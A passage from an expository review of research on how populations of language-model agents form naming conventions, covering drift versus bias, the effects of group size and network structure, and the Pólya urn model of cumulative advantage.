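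Outside linguistics, Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, simulated people who copy a random member of the previous generation or occasionally invent something new. A few inventions became extremely common and most stayed rare, following a power law. They found the same pattern in American first names, patent citations and the decoration of Neolithic pottery from western Germany. The 1990 census sample contained 4,275 different women's names and 1,219 men's, and from these counts the model predicted a steeper curve for women's names, with a difference of 0.13 in the exponent. The measured difference was 0.14 for babies' names by decade, but 0.20 for the census sample itself.

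Bentley and his co-authors concluded that such choices are often "value-neutral". This goes further than the evidence allows, because other processes can produce the same distribution. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, found that almost purely deterministic forces govern the rise and fall of baby names, even though the distribution of their popularity looks like the result of drift. They compare a name's rise and fall to an infection that spreads and fades. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, a review of this research, describes similar objections to explaining dog breeds' popularity by drift. Kandler and Shennan (2013) found that neutral change did not adequately describe how the frequencies of pottery decorations in early Neolithic Central Europe shifted over time.

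A neutral model is still useful as a baseline when it fails. In *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004) found that drift explained the distribution of American dog breeds' popularity in each of 50 years. They then identified the breeds whose popularity had changed too much for drift to explain.

### Tests on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

For the main tests, Tanaka ran the game with three invented names on GPT-4o and on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025. Each model was tested at nine population sizes from 2 to 32, with five runs of 30 population rounds at each size. Once per round, the software prompted each agent for a name and kept the answer out of all records, so that measuring the population did not influence it.

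A run reached consensus when U, calculated from these answers, was at least 0.9. In groups of up to 16 agents, this requires identical answers, while groups of 24 or 32 can have one dissenter.

The results broadly followed the model. For each language model, a single value of α fit the curves for all population sizes. U's early growth per interaction was roughly proportional to 1/N², and the number of interactions needed to reach consensus was roughly proportional to N².

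Tanaka also varied m, the number of names per message, from one to four, using four GPT-4o agents and ten possible names. Early growth fell in proportion to 1/m, as the formula predicts. This is a little surprising, because the formula assumes independent draws, and a language model that writes four names in one answer can choose later names in light of earlier ones. The match with the formula is encouraging, but it comes from a single, very small population size.

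The effect of bias was clearest in a game with two familiar words, Dog and Cat. With 8 GPT-4o agents, the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 it was consistently Cat. A weak preference that chance often overrides in a small group would produce this pattern. Measuring the preference in isolated agents and using it to predict how often Cat wins at each size would provide stronger evidence for the formula. Even that might not be enough, because Llama 3 agents in the earlier experiment with rewards leaned slightly towards Q in their first choices, but their populations always settled on M. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* examines the effect of size in more detail.

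### Whether chance did all the work

The experiments show convincingly that populations can agree without a stated reward, but it is less certain that they do so in the way the Gossip model describes. Tanaka estimated α from the same curves the model was supposed to explain, so the fit tests how speed varies with population size but not the speed itself. Someone could measure α independently by giving a single agent different records and observing how one more name changes its answers. If order does not matter, a full record of ten names drawn from three has only 66 possible compositions, few enough to test them all.

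Tanaka's average consensus times include only runs that were also above the threshold at the end. This leaves out the slowest runs, which are likely to be most common in large groups, so the times for large groups are too short. Accidental agreement makes the times for very small groups too short as well. Two undecided agents choosing among three names give the same answer a third of the time, and this counts as consensus if they also agree at the end of the run. With five runs per size, it is hard to say how much either bias affects the apparent N² law.

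A more serious difficulty is how quickly the agents agreed. If an agent repeated names in proportion to their frequency in its ten-name record, each new name would replace a tenth of the record, so α would be about 0.1 or 0.2. At the higher value, the mean-field formula gives more than 1,100 population rounds for 24 agents to reach consensus on one of three names, but the runs lasted only 30. In any group of that size that agreed within 30 rounds, the agents must have responded to their records much more strongly than this.

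Agents may mostly repeat the last name they received, in which case α would be close to 1 and agreement would still be due to drift. The mean-field formula is unreliable in this range. For 24 agents with α = 1, it gives about 45 rounds, while the exact expression gives about 22, which fits within the runs. An α obtained by fitting the mean-field curve is therefore a poor guide to how strongly an agent responds.

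Alternatively, agents may exaggerate the majority in their records, as in the version of the model with T below 1. An agent whose record contains seven Dogs and three Cats might then say "Dog" nearly every time. Chance would still produce the first imbalance, but the agents' tendency to follow the majority would turn it into consensus. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* develops a similar theory for language models debating a question. It predicts that a collective bias emerges abruptly once conformity exceeds a critical level, which depends on the models' initial bias and on how random their output is.

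The tests of early growth cannot distinguish drift from exaggeration, because in both cases the first imbalance comes from sampling noise and early growth is proportional to 1/N² and to 1/m. Consensus times are more informative. If exaggeration were the main cause, the number of population rounds would increase roughly with the logarithm of N, whereas under drift it increases in proportion to N. Tanaka reports near-quadratic times, counted in interactions, which favours drift, but the missing slow runs and accidental matches affect these measurements. More runs, with no time limit and over a wider range of sizes, would settle the question.

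The prompt is another reason for caution. It offers no reward, but it includes the statement that "both players are choosing a label for the same referent in repeated interactions", from which a model may well infer that it should match. Barrie and Törnberg's objection to the earlier experiment, that models recognise the game from their training data, therefore also applies here. Tanaka's theory does not depend on why agents follow their records, because α covers any cause of imitation. But an agent may imitate more when the prompt suggests a matching game than when the same names appear in an ordinary document. Presenting the record as other people's unrelated choices would show how much of the effect comes from the suggestion of a joint task.

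A later version of the paper, published as *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a prompt closer to practical decisions, in which agents choose among municipal budget plans identified by neutral codes. The paper's concern is that when several options are defensible, a unanimous recommendation might look like the result of deliberation. Neutral codes are useful for testing the mechanism, but actual budget plans differ in what they pay for, and even a slight preference for one could decide the outcome in a large enough group.

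*Cognitive Cells* (2026), a proposal for building AI systems out of many small language models, warns that a deployed group in which drift outweighs selection would reach confident conclusions "that are, in a precise sense, noise". According to the paper, researchers have yet to map the boundary between the two, so an engineer cannot tell from the warning whether a particular system is at risk. Running the system repeatedly from the same start would show whether chance affects the result. But if the same answer wins every time, the cause may be good evidence or a shared bias, and to tell which, researchers need to test the system on a question whose right answer they already know.

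## How group size changes the outcome

In Tanaka's Dog and Cat game, the winner was unpredictable with 8 agents but consistent with 800. Ariel Flint, Luca Aiello, Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Andrea Baronchelli studied the effect of size much more thoroughly in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (*PNAS*, August 2026). Three of them had run the 2025 experiment with rewards, which Flint published under the name Flint Ashery. The new study kept that experiment's rules, including the payoffs of +100 and −50 points and the record of five encounters.

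### Replacing the model with a table

With 10,000 agents, a single population round takes 20,000 answers from a language model, and the researchers allowed runs of up to 1,000 rounds. They avoided needing so many answers by limiting the game to two words, which leaves a modest number of possible records for an agent. An encounter can go four ways, because each of the two agents can say either word. With a memory of five encounters, there is one empty record, 4 records of one encounter, 16 of two, 64 of three, 256 of four and 1,024 of five, for a total of 1,365. In general, a memory of *H* encounters allows *(4^(H+1) − 1)/3* records.

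The researchers put each record into the prompt and read off the probability the model gave each word at the point where its answer would appear. They ignored all other possible outputs, rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1, and stored them in a table. Simulated agents could then choose words without the language model. Each one looked up its current record in the table and drew a word at random with the stored probabilities. In a university press release, Quadir reports that the simulated populations ranged from two agents to a million.

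This shortcut seems sound. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and the words "his" and "her", the researchers compared the table with 1,000 written answers for each of the 64 records of three encounters. Four of the 64 differed at the 5 per cent level, and chance would produce about three. They also ran some populations with the model answering every time, and the winners' shares were close to those in the simulations. This check is weaker because it used 50 runs for each population size with Phi-4 and only 20 with Llama.

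Besides Phi-4, the study covers GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The eleven word pairs include man and woman, old and young, and Black and White. The researchers picked pairs on which earlier work had found language models especially prone to bias, so the results cannot show how common collective bias is among words in general. For each model and pair, they simulated 1,000 populations of 24 agents. A run counted as reaching consensus once at least 98 per cent of the last *3N* encounters were matches, where *N* is the number of agents.

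The words are only labels for moves in a points game, and the prompt gives them no other meaning, so when a population settles on "woman", that choice is not an opinion about women.

### Preferences amplified, created and reversed

Three kinds of mismatch appeared between the agents' first preferences and the share of populations that settled on each word, and both Llama and GPT-4o showed all three.

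- **Amplified:** agents already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and populations settled on "Mexican" more often than that leaning would suggest.
- **Created:** agents had no measurable preference between "White" and "African", but populations favoured "African".
- **Reversed:** agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations favoured "gay".

Populations of different models often favoured different words. Their agents had nearly identical first preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi-4 populations favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his". For any given word pair, Llama populations settled on the same word almost every time, while GPT-4o populations showed only mild collective bias at this size.

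Amplification is the least surprising of these results, because a slight preference also grows in the minimal naming game. Phi-4 populations matched that simple model most closely, but even they departed strongly from its predictions on five of the eleven pairs.

It is harder to show that a group of neutral agents can create a bias. Reading the probabilities directly avoids the sampling error of the 2025 tests, but the researchers still count a model as neutral if its first choices split 50.5 to 49.5. In Tanaka's model of drift, with 24 agents, one name per message and α = 0.2, a bias of that size would make the favoured name win about 92 per cent of the time. Tanaka's model describes a different game, but it shows how a bias that the group seems to have created could be a small existing bias that the group amplified.

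Reversal is better evidence of a mechanism other than amplification, since amplifying a preference for "straight" could never make "gay" win. As with M's wins over Q in the 2025 experiment, the likely explanation is that agents respond unevenly to mixed records. An agent makes about 40 choices in a run of 20 population rounds, and all but the first depend on its record, so the later choices can outweigh the first preference.

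In larger groups, agents' later choices have more influence on which word wins. Among Llama agents, the reversal towards "gay" appears only in groups of six or more. In a very small group, a word that gets ahead in the first few encounters soon fills most of the agents' records, so their first preference tends to decide the winner. Agents in a larger group take longer to agree and spend more of that time with mixed records.

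### From a likely winner to a certain one

For every model and word pair, one word became more likely to win as the population grew. Flint and colleagues call it the strong word and its rival the weak word. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs won by "African" rose gradually, from 59.9 per cent with 3 agents to 72.0 per cent with 10, 98.1 per cent with 100, and practically all runs with 1,000.

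These four figures also help show when luck matters. If it matters mainly at the start, because agents afterwards follow whichever name is ahead, then the early lead is the sum of many separate choices. Its random part shrinks with the square root of the number of agents, while the bias stays the same. In Tanaka's model, by contrast, luck affects the outcome until the end, and each added agent multiplies the odds in favour of the stronger name by the same factor. The table compares the two calculations' predictions for the other group sizes, with both set to match the result for 10 agents.

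| Agents | Runs won by "African" | Prediction if luck matters mainly early | Prediction from Tanaka's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 62.5% | 57.0% |
| 10 | 72.0% | (matched) | (matched) |
| 100 | 98.1% | 96.7% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The difference is clearest at 100 agents. "White" still won about one run in 53, whereas the early-luck calculation predicts one in 31 and Tanaka's formula predicts one in about 13,000. These figures suggest that agents rewarded for matching follow the majority more strongly than agents in the pure drift model do. But one word pair on one model is not conclusive, and both calculations treat the bias as constant, although a GPT-4o agent's bias depends on its record.

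Above a certain size, every run that reached consensus ended on the strong word, and Flint and colleagues call the outcome deterministic. In some cases, though, the weak word may still win, but too rarely to show up in the runs. If it wins none of 1,000 runs, its true chance of winning could still be as high as 0.3 per cent.

Exceptions disappeared at very different group sizes. Two Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall" agreed on the same word every time, while Qwen populations choosing between "Black" and "White" remained somewhat unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. Part of this range comes from how random early errors average out in larger groups. If these errors shrink with the square root of group size, a bias half as strong needs four times as many agents to become equally reliable. A bias about 70 times weaker would then raise the threshold from 2 agents to 10,000. Under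 Tanaka's formula, where the critical size is roughly *α/(m|h|)*, the bias would have to be 5,000 times weaker.

Adding agents would make the result more repeatable but no better justified, because the model's bias would account for more of the outcome and luck for less. Someone who tested ten GPT-4o agents a few times might see both words win and conclude that either could become the convention, although a thousand agents would choose "African" almost every time.

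### Stable and unstable agreement

To explain why large populations become so predictable, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field approximation that follows the share of the population with each possible record. Let *x_k* be the share of agents with record *k*. Then

*dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)*.

In one unit of time, each agent has one encounter on average. The term *−x_k* removes agents with record *k*, because each encounter rewrites their record. The double sum adds the agents that end up with record *k*. The product *x_i x_j* is the chance that an agent with record *i* meets an agent with record *j*, and *P_k(i, j)* is the chance that the encounter turns record *i* into record *k*. Each of the 1,365 records has its own equation, and all the probabilities come from the table. The equations are deterministic, so a given start always leads to the same result.

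A population in full agreement stays there if agents whose records contain only one word always repeat it. The consensus is stable if the population would also return to it after a disturbance. Suppose everyone in a large population says "straight" until one agent says "gay". The stray word enters the speaker's and the partner's records and remains in each for the next five encounters. If it leads to fewer than one further "gay" on average, it dies out and the consensus is stable. Above one, it spreads through the population.

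The preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* gives the rate at which small disturbances to a consensus grow or shrink for each model and word. For Llama, the rate near a consensus on "straight" is +0.255, so a disturbance doubles in just under three encounters per agent. Near a consensus on "gay", the rate is −0.060, so a disturbance halves in about twelve. A large Llama population therefore cannot maintain a consensus on "straight", the word its agents prefer at first, but can maintain one on "gay".

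For GPT-4o, agreement on either "White" or "African" is stable, with rates of −0.616 and −0.918 respectively. Which word wins depends on the basin of attraction the population starts in. A word's basin of attraction is the set of mixtures of records from which the population would end up agreeing on that word. Every run begins with empty records, and from there a very large GPT-4o population always moves towards "African". It would stay with "White" if it already agreed on that word, but it can't reach that agreement by itself.

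In a small population, a few chance matches can carry the group across the watershed. This is probably the other reason thresholds vary so much. Even a population of thousands may sometimes cross if its usual path runs close to the watershed. But if the weak word's consensus is unstable, a large population that crossed would not stay at that consensus. For Qwen with "Black" and "White", both agreements are stable, with rates of −0.419 and −0.577, which fits its very high threshold. The rates alone cannot predict a threshold, though, because they describe what happens near full agreement, and the path begins far from it.

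### Populations that never agree

Some large Llama populations failed to settle on either word. With "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable (+0.207 and +0.169). When one word is close to being used by everyone, the other spreads again, so the population keeps using both. With "old" and "young", agreement on one word is unstable, while disturbances to agreement on the other neither grow nor shrink noticeably.

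Small Llama populations did agree on these pairs. With only a few agents, a lucky series of matches can remove one word from every record, and the agents are then unlikely to bring it back. The 98 per cent rule also stops the simulation soon afterwards, before a stray word has had much chance to spread. Such a series is extremely unlikely in a large population, and the share of runs that reached consensus fell once the groups passed a certain size.

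The opposite happened with Qwen and the pair "husband" and "wife". A few small populations failed to agree, while large ones reliably settled on the strong word. According to the mean-field analysis, agreement on the strong word is stable, but disturbances near agreement on the weak word neither grow nor shrink. A small group that comes close to agreeing on the weak word by chance can therefore remain there without reaching full agreement.

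### How many rounds agreement takes

In groups of intermediate size, the most common time to consensus grew with the logarithm of the number of agents. If this pattern held throughout, going from 100 agents to 10,000 would double the number of population rounds. Under pure drift, the rounds grow in proportion to the number of agents, so the same increase would multiply them by 100.

Consensus time grows with the logarithm of population size when a word's lead grows in proportion to its size. In a population of *N* agents, chance typically gives one word an early lead of about *1/√N*. If the lead grows at a rate *r* per round, it is about *e^(rt)/√N* after *t* rounds, and it becomes large when *t* is about *ln(N)/(2r)*. Under pure drift, the lead doesn't reinforce itself, and each round moves the population's average by about *1/√N* in a random direction. These steps partly cancel, so reaching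 consensus takes about *N* rounds.

Simpler models show both patterns. In the voter model, listeners copy speakers. Zhang, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Social Influencing and Associated Random Walk Models*, calculated that *N* agents starting from an even split need about 0.69 × *N* rounds to reach agreement, which is 69 rounds for 100 agents and 6,900 for 10,000. In the naming game with two words, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of *N*. Simulations by Baronchelli and colleagues had already pointed to this result for populations that start with half the agents knowing each word. Foxall (2017), in *The Naming Game on the complete graph*, proved that once only two words remain, the time is at most a constant times the logarithm of *N*.

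Once groups were large enough that the strong word always won, the usual time to consensus among the language-model agents stopped growing with group size. This makes sense if the early lead comes from bias, because such a lead doesn't shrink as the population grows. The 98 per cent rule probably helps too, since a run can end before the last few agents switch words. In fairly large groups, runs that ended on the weak word took longer than the others, and in still larger groups no runs ended on it.

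Tanaka tested GPT-4o, one of the four models in the *PNAS* study, and found consensus times close to those the drift law predicts. The choice of model alone therefore cannot explain the contrast between the two studies, but several features of the games might.

In Tanaka's game, only the listener learns from an encounter, whereas both agents learn in the game with rewards. This difference is unlikely to matter, because the naming game that Zhang and colleagues analysed also changes only the listener and still follows the logarithmic law. Unlike the voter model, their naming game includes agents that hold both words, and these agents allow a lead to grow on average.

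The record in the rewarded game could have a similar effect. Points are at stake in every encounter, so the obvious choice is the word that recent partners have used more often. Tanaka's agents have no such incentive, so they may follow the majority less closely.

Bias could also contribute. Tanaka's law assumes a neutral start, which the main tests approximated by using meaningless strings. Flint and colleagues deliberately chose loaded words instead. Even in Tanaka's model, a large enough biased population moves steadily towards the favoured name, and the number of rounds it needs does not grow in proportion to its size.

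Part of the contrast may also come from how the times were measured. Tanaka averaged the times in groups of no more than 32 agents and stopped after 30 rounds, while Flint and colleagues report the most common time in far larger groups. A few very slow runs raise an average without changing the most common time. Applying the table method to Tanaka's game could remove this difference. With two names and a record of the last ten received, there are only 2,047 possible records, even if order matters, so populations of thousands would be easy to simulate.

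### Where the size effect might not hold

In some settings, larger groups coordinate less well. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied agents that choose between two opinions and tend to follow the majority. They found that this tendency weakens as the group grows, and that beyond a critical size the agents no longer coordinate. Their agents see the state of the whole population, whereas an agent in the naming game sees five encounters regardless of group size.

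*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a different pattern in other agents that exchange opinions. It includes tests of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini on three pairs of opinions, in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, conformity to the majority stayed about the same or rose slightly, while bias towards one opinion tended to fall. If conformity grows relative to bias, a large group may be better able to keep an opinion its members would not choose alone, so its initial mix of opinions could matter more. Group size therefore has no single effect on groups of language models, and the shift from luck to bias has so far been shown only in naming games.

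Within the naming game, the shift seems fairly robust. Flint and colleagues found the same pattern with equal rewards and penalties, other memory lengths and other temperatures. When agents exchanged short justifications along with their words, bias still emerged from neutral starts and strengthened with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur.

The models are a more serious limitation because all four date from 2024 or early 2025. Alibaba designed QwQ-32B to reason at length before answering, but the experiment recorded its choice before it did any reasoning. A newer model that reasons before choosing could respond differently to the same record. Each population also consisted of copies of a single model. The models' disagreement over "her" and "his" makes it hard to guess what a mixed group would do, because copies of different models might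 push the group in opposite directions.

The method is practical because it is limited to two words. With the ten letters of the 2025 experiment and the same five-encounter memory, the table would need about 10 billion records. Every number in the table comes from a single model tested on its own, which contradicts Quadir's claim in the press release that "no amount of single-agent evaluation" will reveal outcomes that appear only in groups. For agents that read long documents and conversations, however, nobody could test every possible record, and running whole groups at several sizes may be the only practical option.

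"Misalignment" in the study's title refers to the gap between what individual agents would choose at first and what the group settles on. Flint and colleagues distinguish this from a conflict with human values, so a population that overturned its agents' harmful initial preference would still count as misaligned.

Finally, any agent in these simulations can meet any other. In most real systems, agents would exchange messages mainly with a few others. Ten agents that mostly message each other might then behave like a group of ten even inside a population of thousands, so luck would matter more than the size of the whole population suggests.

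## Naming games on networks

A population whose members mostly meet within smaller groups can end up with several conventions without any dispute between the groups. Suppose 96 agents form four groups of 24 that never meet, and each group settles by drift on one of three equally likely names. Each of the other three groups has a one-in-three chance of matching the first group's name, so all four agree with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 4 per cent. They end up with two names 52 per cent of the time and all three names 44 per cent.

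A shared bias makes drift less likely to cause such a division, especially if the groups are large. In the study of group size, GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 72 per cent of runs with 10 agents and 98.1 per cent with 100. At those rates, four isolated groups of 10 would all choose the same word about 27 per cent of the time, and four groups of 100 about 93 per cent.

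### What links between groups do

If the groups exchange some messages, whether their different names survive depends on how agents respond to a name from outside. In Tanaka's Gossip model, a listener moves a fraction α of the way towards whatever it hears. Suppose there are two equal groups and a share *f* of the messages each agent receives comes from the other group. The expected difference between the groups then shrinks by a fraction 2α*f* in each population round. With α = 0.2 and *f* = 5 per cent, it halves in about 35 rounds, so a difference that arises by chance tends to fade.

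The minimal naming game is different because agents can discard a name from outside. An agent that knows only A and hears B from a member of the other group adds B to its list. If a member of its own group then says A to it, it deletes B again. For two equal groups that have settled on opposite names, the lead *u* of each group's own name changes at the rate

*du/dt = [z(1 − 2f) − f] × u*,

where *z* is again the fraction of agents that hold both names. Without contact, *f* is zero and the equation is the same as for a single population. With 5 per cent of encounters between groups, the two names can balance. About 94 per cent of each group then hold only their own name, 6 per cent hold both, and fewer than 1 per cent hold only the other group's name.

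Palombi and Toti (2016), in *Topological aspects of the multi-language phases of the Naming Game*, found that in an infinitely large population, groups keep separate names indefinitely only if the links between them number at most about 10 to 20 per cent of the links within them. For two equal groups under their interaction rules, the threshold is about 13 per cent, at which about 12 per cent of encounters are between groups. In the voter model, where agents simply copy one another, groups do not keep separate names indefinitely, however few links join them.

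In a finite population, a lucky series of encounters eventually spreads one name across the communities, but this can take very long. Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues (2006), in *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks*, found such long-lived divisions in networks with separate communities. According to *Dynamical Phenomena on Complex Networks*, the boundaries between names get stuck on the few links between communities. Differences in community size delay agreement further. *Opinion formation in time-varying social networks* (2012) explains that most encounters then take place inside a large community that already agrees, so they succeed without changing anything.

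Boundaries can also last in a network without separate communities. When agents on a ring meet only their nearest neighbours, they soon form stretches that share a name, separated by agents that know two names. Encounters move each boundary back and forth at random, and a stretch disappears only when its two boundaries meet. A random walk takes about four times as long to cover twice the distance, so doubling the number of agents on a ring roughly quadruples the population rounds needed for consensus. If any agent can meet any other, doubling the number of agents multiplies the rounds by only about 1.4.

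### People on three kinds of network

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) tested the effect of networks on people recruited online. Two players saw the same picture of a face and had 20 seconds to type a name for it. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they did not. Players then learned their partner's choice, but they did not know the group's size or how many of its members they could meet.

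On the ring, each player could meet the two nearest people on each side. In the random network, each player had four fixed partners from anywhere in the group. In the mixed groups, anyone could meet anyone. There were 13 trials, not counting those with groups of 12, which behaved similarly on every network.

| Network | Trials | Group sizes | Average share using the most popular name |
|---|---|---|---|
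| Ring | 4 | 24 and 48 | 30% |
| Random | 3 | 24 and 48 | 33% |
| Mixed | 6 | 24, 48 and 96 | 96% |

Only the mixed groups reached a single convention. Players on the ring matched more often at first because they kept meeting the same partners, and in some trials half of the encounters were matches by the fourth round. But their match rate levelled off below 75 per cent, and no name spread to more than 45 per cent of the group. The mixed groups failed more often at the start, which kept pairs and neighbourhoods from settling on their own names.

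These trials were too short to show that the divisions would last. Everyone plays once per round in this experiment, which is half a population round as defined earlier, so the trials on the ring and the random network lasted only about 12 to 15 population rounds. The players' choices matched the minimal naming game 95 per cent of the time, and simulations of that game predict eventual consensus on all three networks. The time to consensus should grow with group size in random networks much as it does in mixed groups, so the divisions there were probably an early stage of agreement. Consensus on a large ring could take far longer.

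### Sixteen agents with short and long records

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave language-model agents a similar task on eight different networks, with records of the last two, five or ten encounters. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and chose among ten letters, with the same payoffs as in the 2025 experiment. Each population had 16 agents, each with three fixed partners. There were 18 runs of every combination of network and record length, 432 in all, and each run lasted 100 population rounds. In 2,000 prompts with empty records, the model chose the ten letters about equally often.

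The paper calls four of the networks "decentralized" and four "centralized". "Centralized" may mislead, because every agent has the same number of partners and there is no central hub. In the centralized networks, an agent's partners are often each other's partners too, and the two agents farthest apart are six to nine steps from each other, compared with three to six in the decentralized networks. "Clustered" is a clearer name for the centralized networks, and "open" for the decentralized ones.

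Longer records slowed settling in open networks and sped it up in clustered ones. The table gives the average time to settle, converted to population rounds, and the share of encounters at the end that were matches.

| Encounters remembered | Open: rounds to settle | Open: matches | Clustered: rounds to settle | Clustered: matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 99.6% | 58 | 94.2% |
| 5 | 30 | 91.5% | 18 | 90.6% |
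| 10 | 38 | 85.2% | 12 | 89.1% |

A run counts as settled once the number of letters in use stays no more than half a letter above its final level, even if that level is three letters rather than one. Clustered networks ended with more letters in use than open ones, and longer records increased the number in both. When agents remembered ten encounters, the clustered networks settled quickest but still used more letters than the open ones.

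Mehdizadeh and Hilbert report the average number of letters, but not how many runs ended with one convention, with several local ones, or without a stable pattern. After about 12 population rounds, at least half of the runs had three letters or fewer still in use, and only a minority had reached one. The final count is also only a rough measure of division. It includes every letter any agent used in the last 50 encounters, so a single stray choice counts as much as a convention shared by eight agents.

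The match rate can also be high when the population is divided, so an engineer who monitored only whether pairs of agents understood each other could easily miss the division. Each network has 24 links. If eight agents always say M, the other eight always say Q, and only two links connect the two groups, then the other 22 links produce matches, a success rate of 92 per cent. If the same agents were paired at random, only 47 per cent of encounters would be matches.

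### Why longer memory can preserve a division

Agents mostly chose the letter their recent partners had used most often. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that this rule, which game theorists call fictitious play, predicted choices better than a rule based on an agent's own past rewards. It may also explain why memory matters so much at the edge of a cluster.

Suppose an agent has two partners that always say M and one that always says Q, and it says whichever letter it has heard more often in the encounters it remembers, breaking ties at random. If it remembers two encounters, it says Q a third of the time, as often as it hears Q. On average it behaves like an agent that copies, and copying does not preserve a division between clusters. If it remembers five encounters, it says Q 21 per cent of the time, and with ten only about 14 per cent. Longer memory thus makes the agent exaggerate the local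 majority, which helps its cluster keep its own letter.

In an open network, an agent's partners are less likely to have agreed with each other, so a long record often contains several letters, some of them out of date. Such a record takes longer to change, which probably explains why settling is slower. Real agents may not break ties at random and may give recent encounters more weight, so the percentages are only illustrative.

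In all eight networks, agents that lay on more of the shortest routes between other agents matched their partners less often. The disadvantage was larger when agents remembered five or ten encounters than when they remembered two. These agents connect different parts of the network, so they receive different letters from different parts, and a longer memory holds more of the conflicting letters.

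The researchers did not rerun whole populations with other models, so it is uncertain whether those models would produce the same divisions. They did show 240 of Gemini's records to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4 per cent of cases and GPT-4o mini in 94.2 per cent, which supports the account of individual choices. But in the 2025 experiment, uneven responses to a few records were enough to decide which letter won.

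### Large networks without separate groups

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) placed much larger populations, of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, on networks. It reused the response tables from the study of group size, with the same four models and eleven word pairs, and ran simulations for up to 100,000 population rounds. For 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached consensus on every network.

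Sparse networks often delayed agreement. When each Qwen agent had four random partners, populations took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as when anyone could meet anyone. With 16 partners, they took at most 1.8 times as long. To test whether fixed partners mattered, the researchers reshuffled all the links before every encounter. This cut the typical time to consensus by 14 per cent, and by 45 per cent in the ten slowest cases. Lasting partnerships had evidently supported local agreements that slowed agreement across the population.

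Local agreement can also help a population reach consensus. In large mixed populations, Llama agents never settled on either "old" or "young", but with four fixed partners each, they reached consensus in every run. They failed again when the researchers reshuffled the links. For "less" and "more", fixed partners helped in only a tenth of the runs with 1,000 agents and in none of the runs with larger populations.

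In two cases the network also changed which convention won. Mixed populations of 1,000 GPT-4o agents chose "she" over "he" in 95 per cent of runs, but sparse populations, in which each agent had four fixed partners, chose "he" in 71 per cent. With 100,000 agents, the mixed populations always chose "she" and the sparse ones always chose "he". Two separate groups could therefore reach different conventions solely because their networks differ.

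### Lasting division or slow agreement

The large simulations show that sparse links alone rarely prevent consensus if the runs are long enough, but their networks connect agents at random, so they do not show what happens to weakly linked groups. The clustered networks of 16 agents are closer to that case, but 100 population rounds may be too few to reach consensus. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert defend this length by citing Dall'Asta and colleagues' finding that the number of encounters needed grows roughly as the population size to the power of 1.4. That rule describes how the number grows but does not give the number for a particular population, and Dall'Asta and colleagues made an exception for networks with communities.

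Even if a division held steady throughout an experiment, that would be weak evidence that it was permanent. If all 18 runs of one combination settled after 12 rounds and were still divided after 100, the groups could still have an almost 0.2 per cent chance of merging in any given round. At that rate, half of the runs would reach agreement within about 370 more rounds.

Varying the population size would be more informative than waiting. If the boundaries between groups only wander, as on a ring, the time to consensus should grow as a modest power of the number of agents. If each group keeps restoring its own name, as in Palombi and Toti's theory, only an unusual series of encounters can end the division, and such a series should become exponentially rarer as the groups grow. Adding links between the groups would also help distinguish the two cases. Agreement should speed up gradually if the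 boundaries wander, but if the groups restore their names, the division should end rather suddenly once the number of links passes a threshold.

Researchers could also start the groups on different names, rather than wait for a division to arise by chance, and see whether the boundary moves. Passaro and colleagues' simulations already run for 100,000 rounds, so these tests would mainly require placing the same simulated agents in weakly linked groups.

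## Early recommendations in parallel song markets

An agent in a naming game keeps a record of only its last five or ten encounters, so the early ones drop out. A chart of the most downloaded songs, in contrast, counts every download since the chart began, so the first listeners' choices can still influence the last listeners. A song that gets ahead early attracts more downloads because it is ahead, which is another case of cumulative advantage.

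### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of this process is the Pólya urn, named after George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is two in three.

Red's expected share never changes, because the chance that the next added ball is red equals red's current share. The expected value of a name's average probability also stays constant in Tanaka's model of drift, but the actual value wanders until one name has won. In the urn, red's share settles because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. The tenth ball can change red's share by several percentage points, but the thousandth changes it by less than a tenth of a point.

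The final share of red balls differs from run to run. At the start, every share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely, and the early draws affect the result most. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75 per cent chance of ending in the majority. If 24 of the 32 balls are red after 30 draws, red's final share has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 67 and 83 per cent. A large red majority is due to chance, though someone who saw only the finished urn might look for another reason.

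### Lock-in among competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied a stronger kind of feedback. In his model, people choose one at a time between two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. The simplest version, from Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), has two equally common kinds of buyer, one that naturally prefers A and one that prefers B, arriving in random order.

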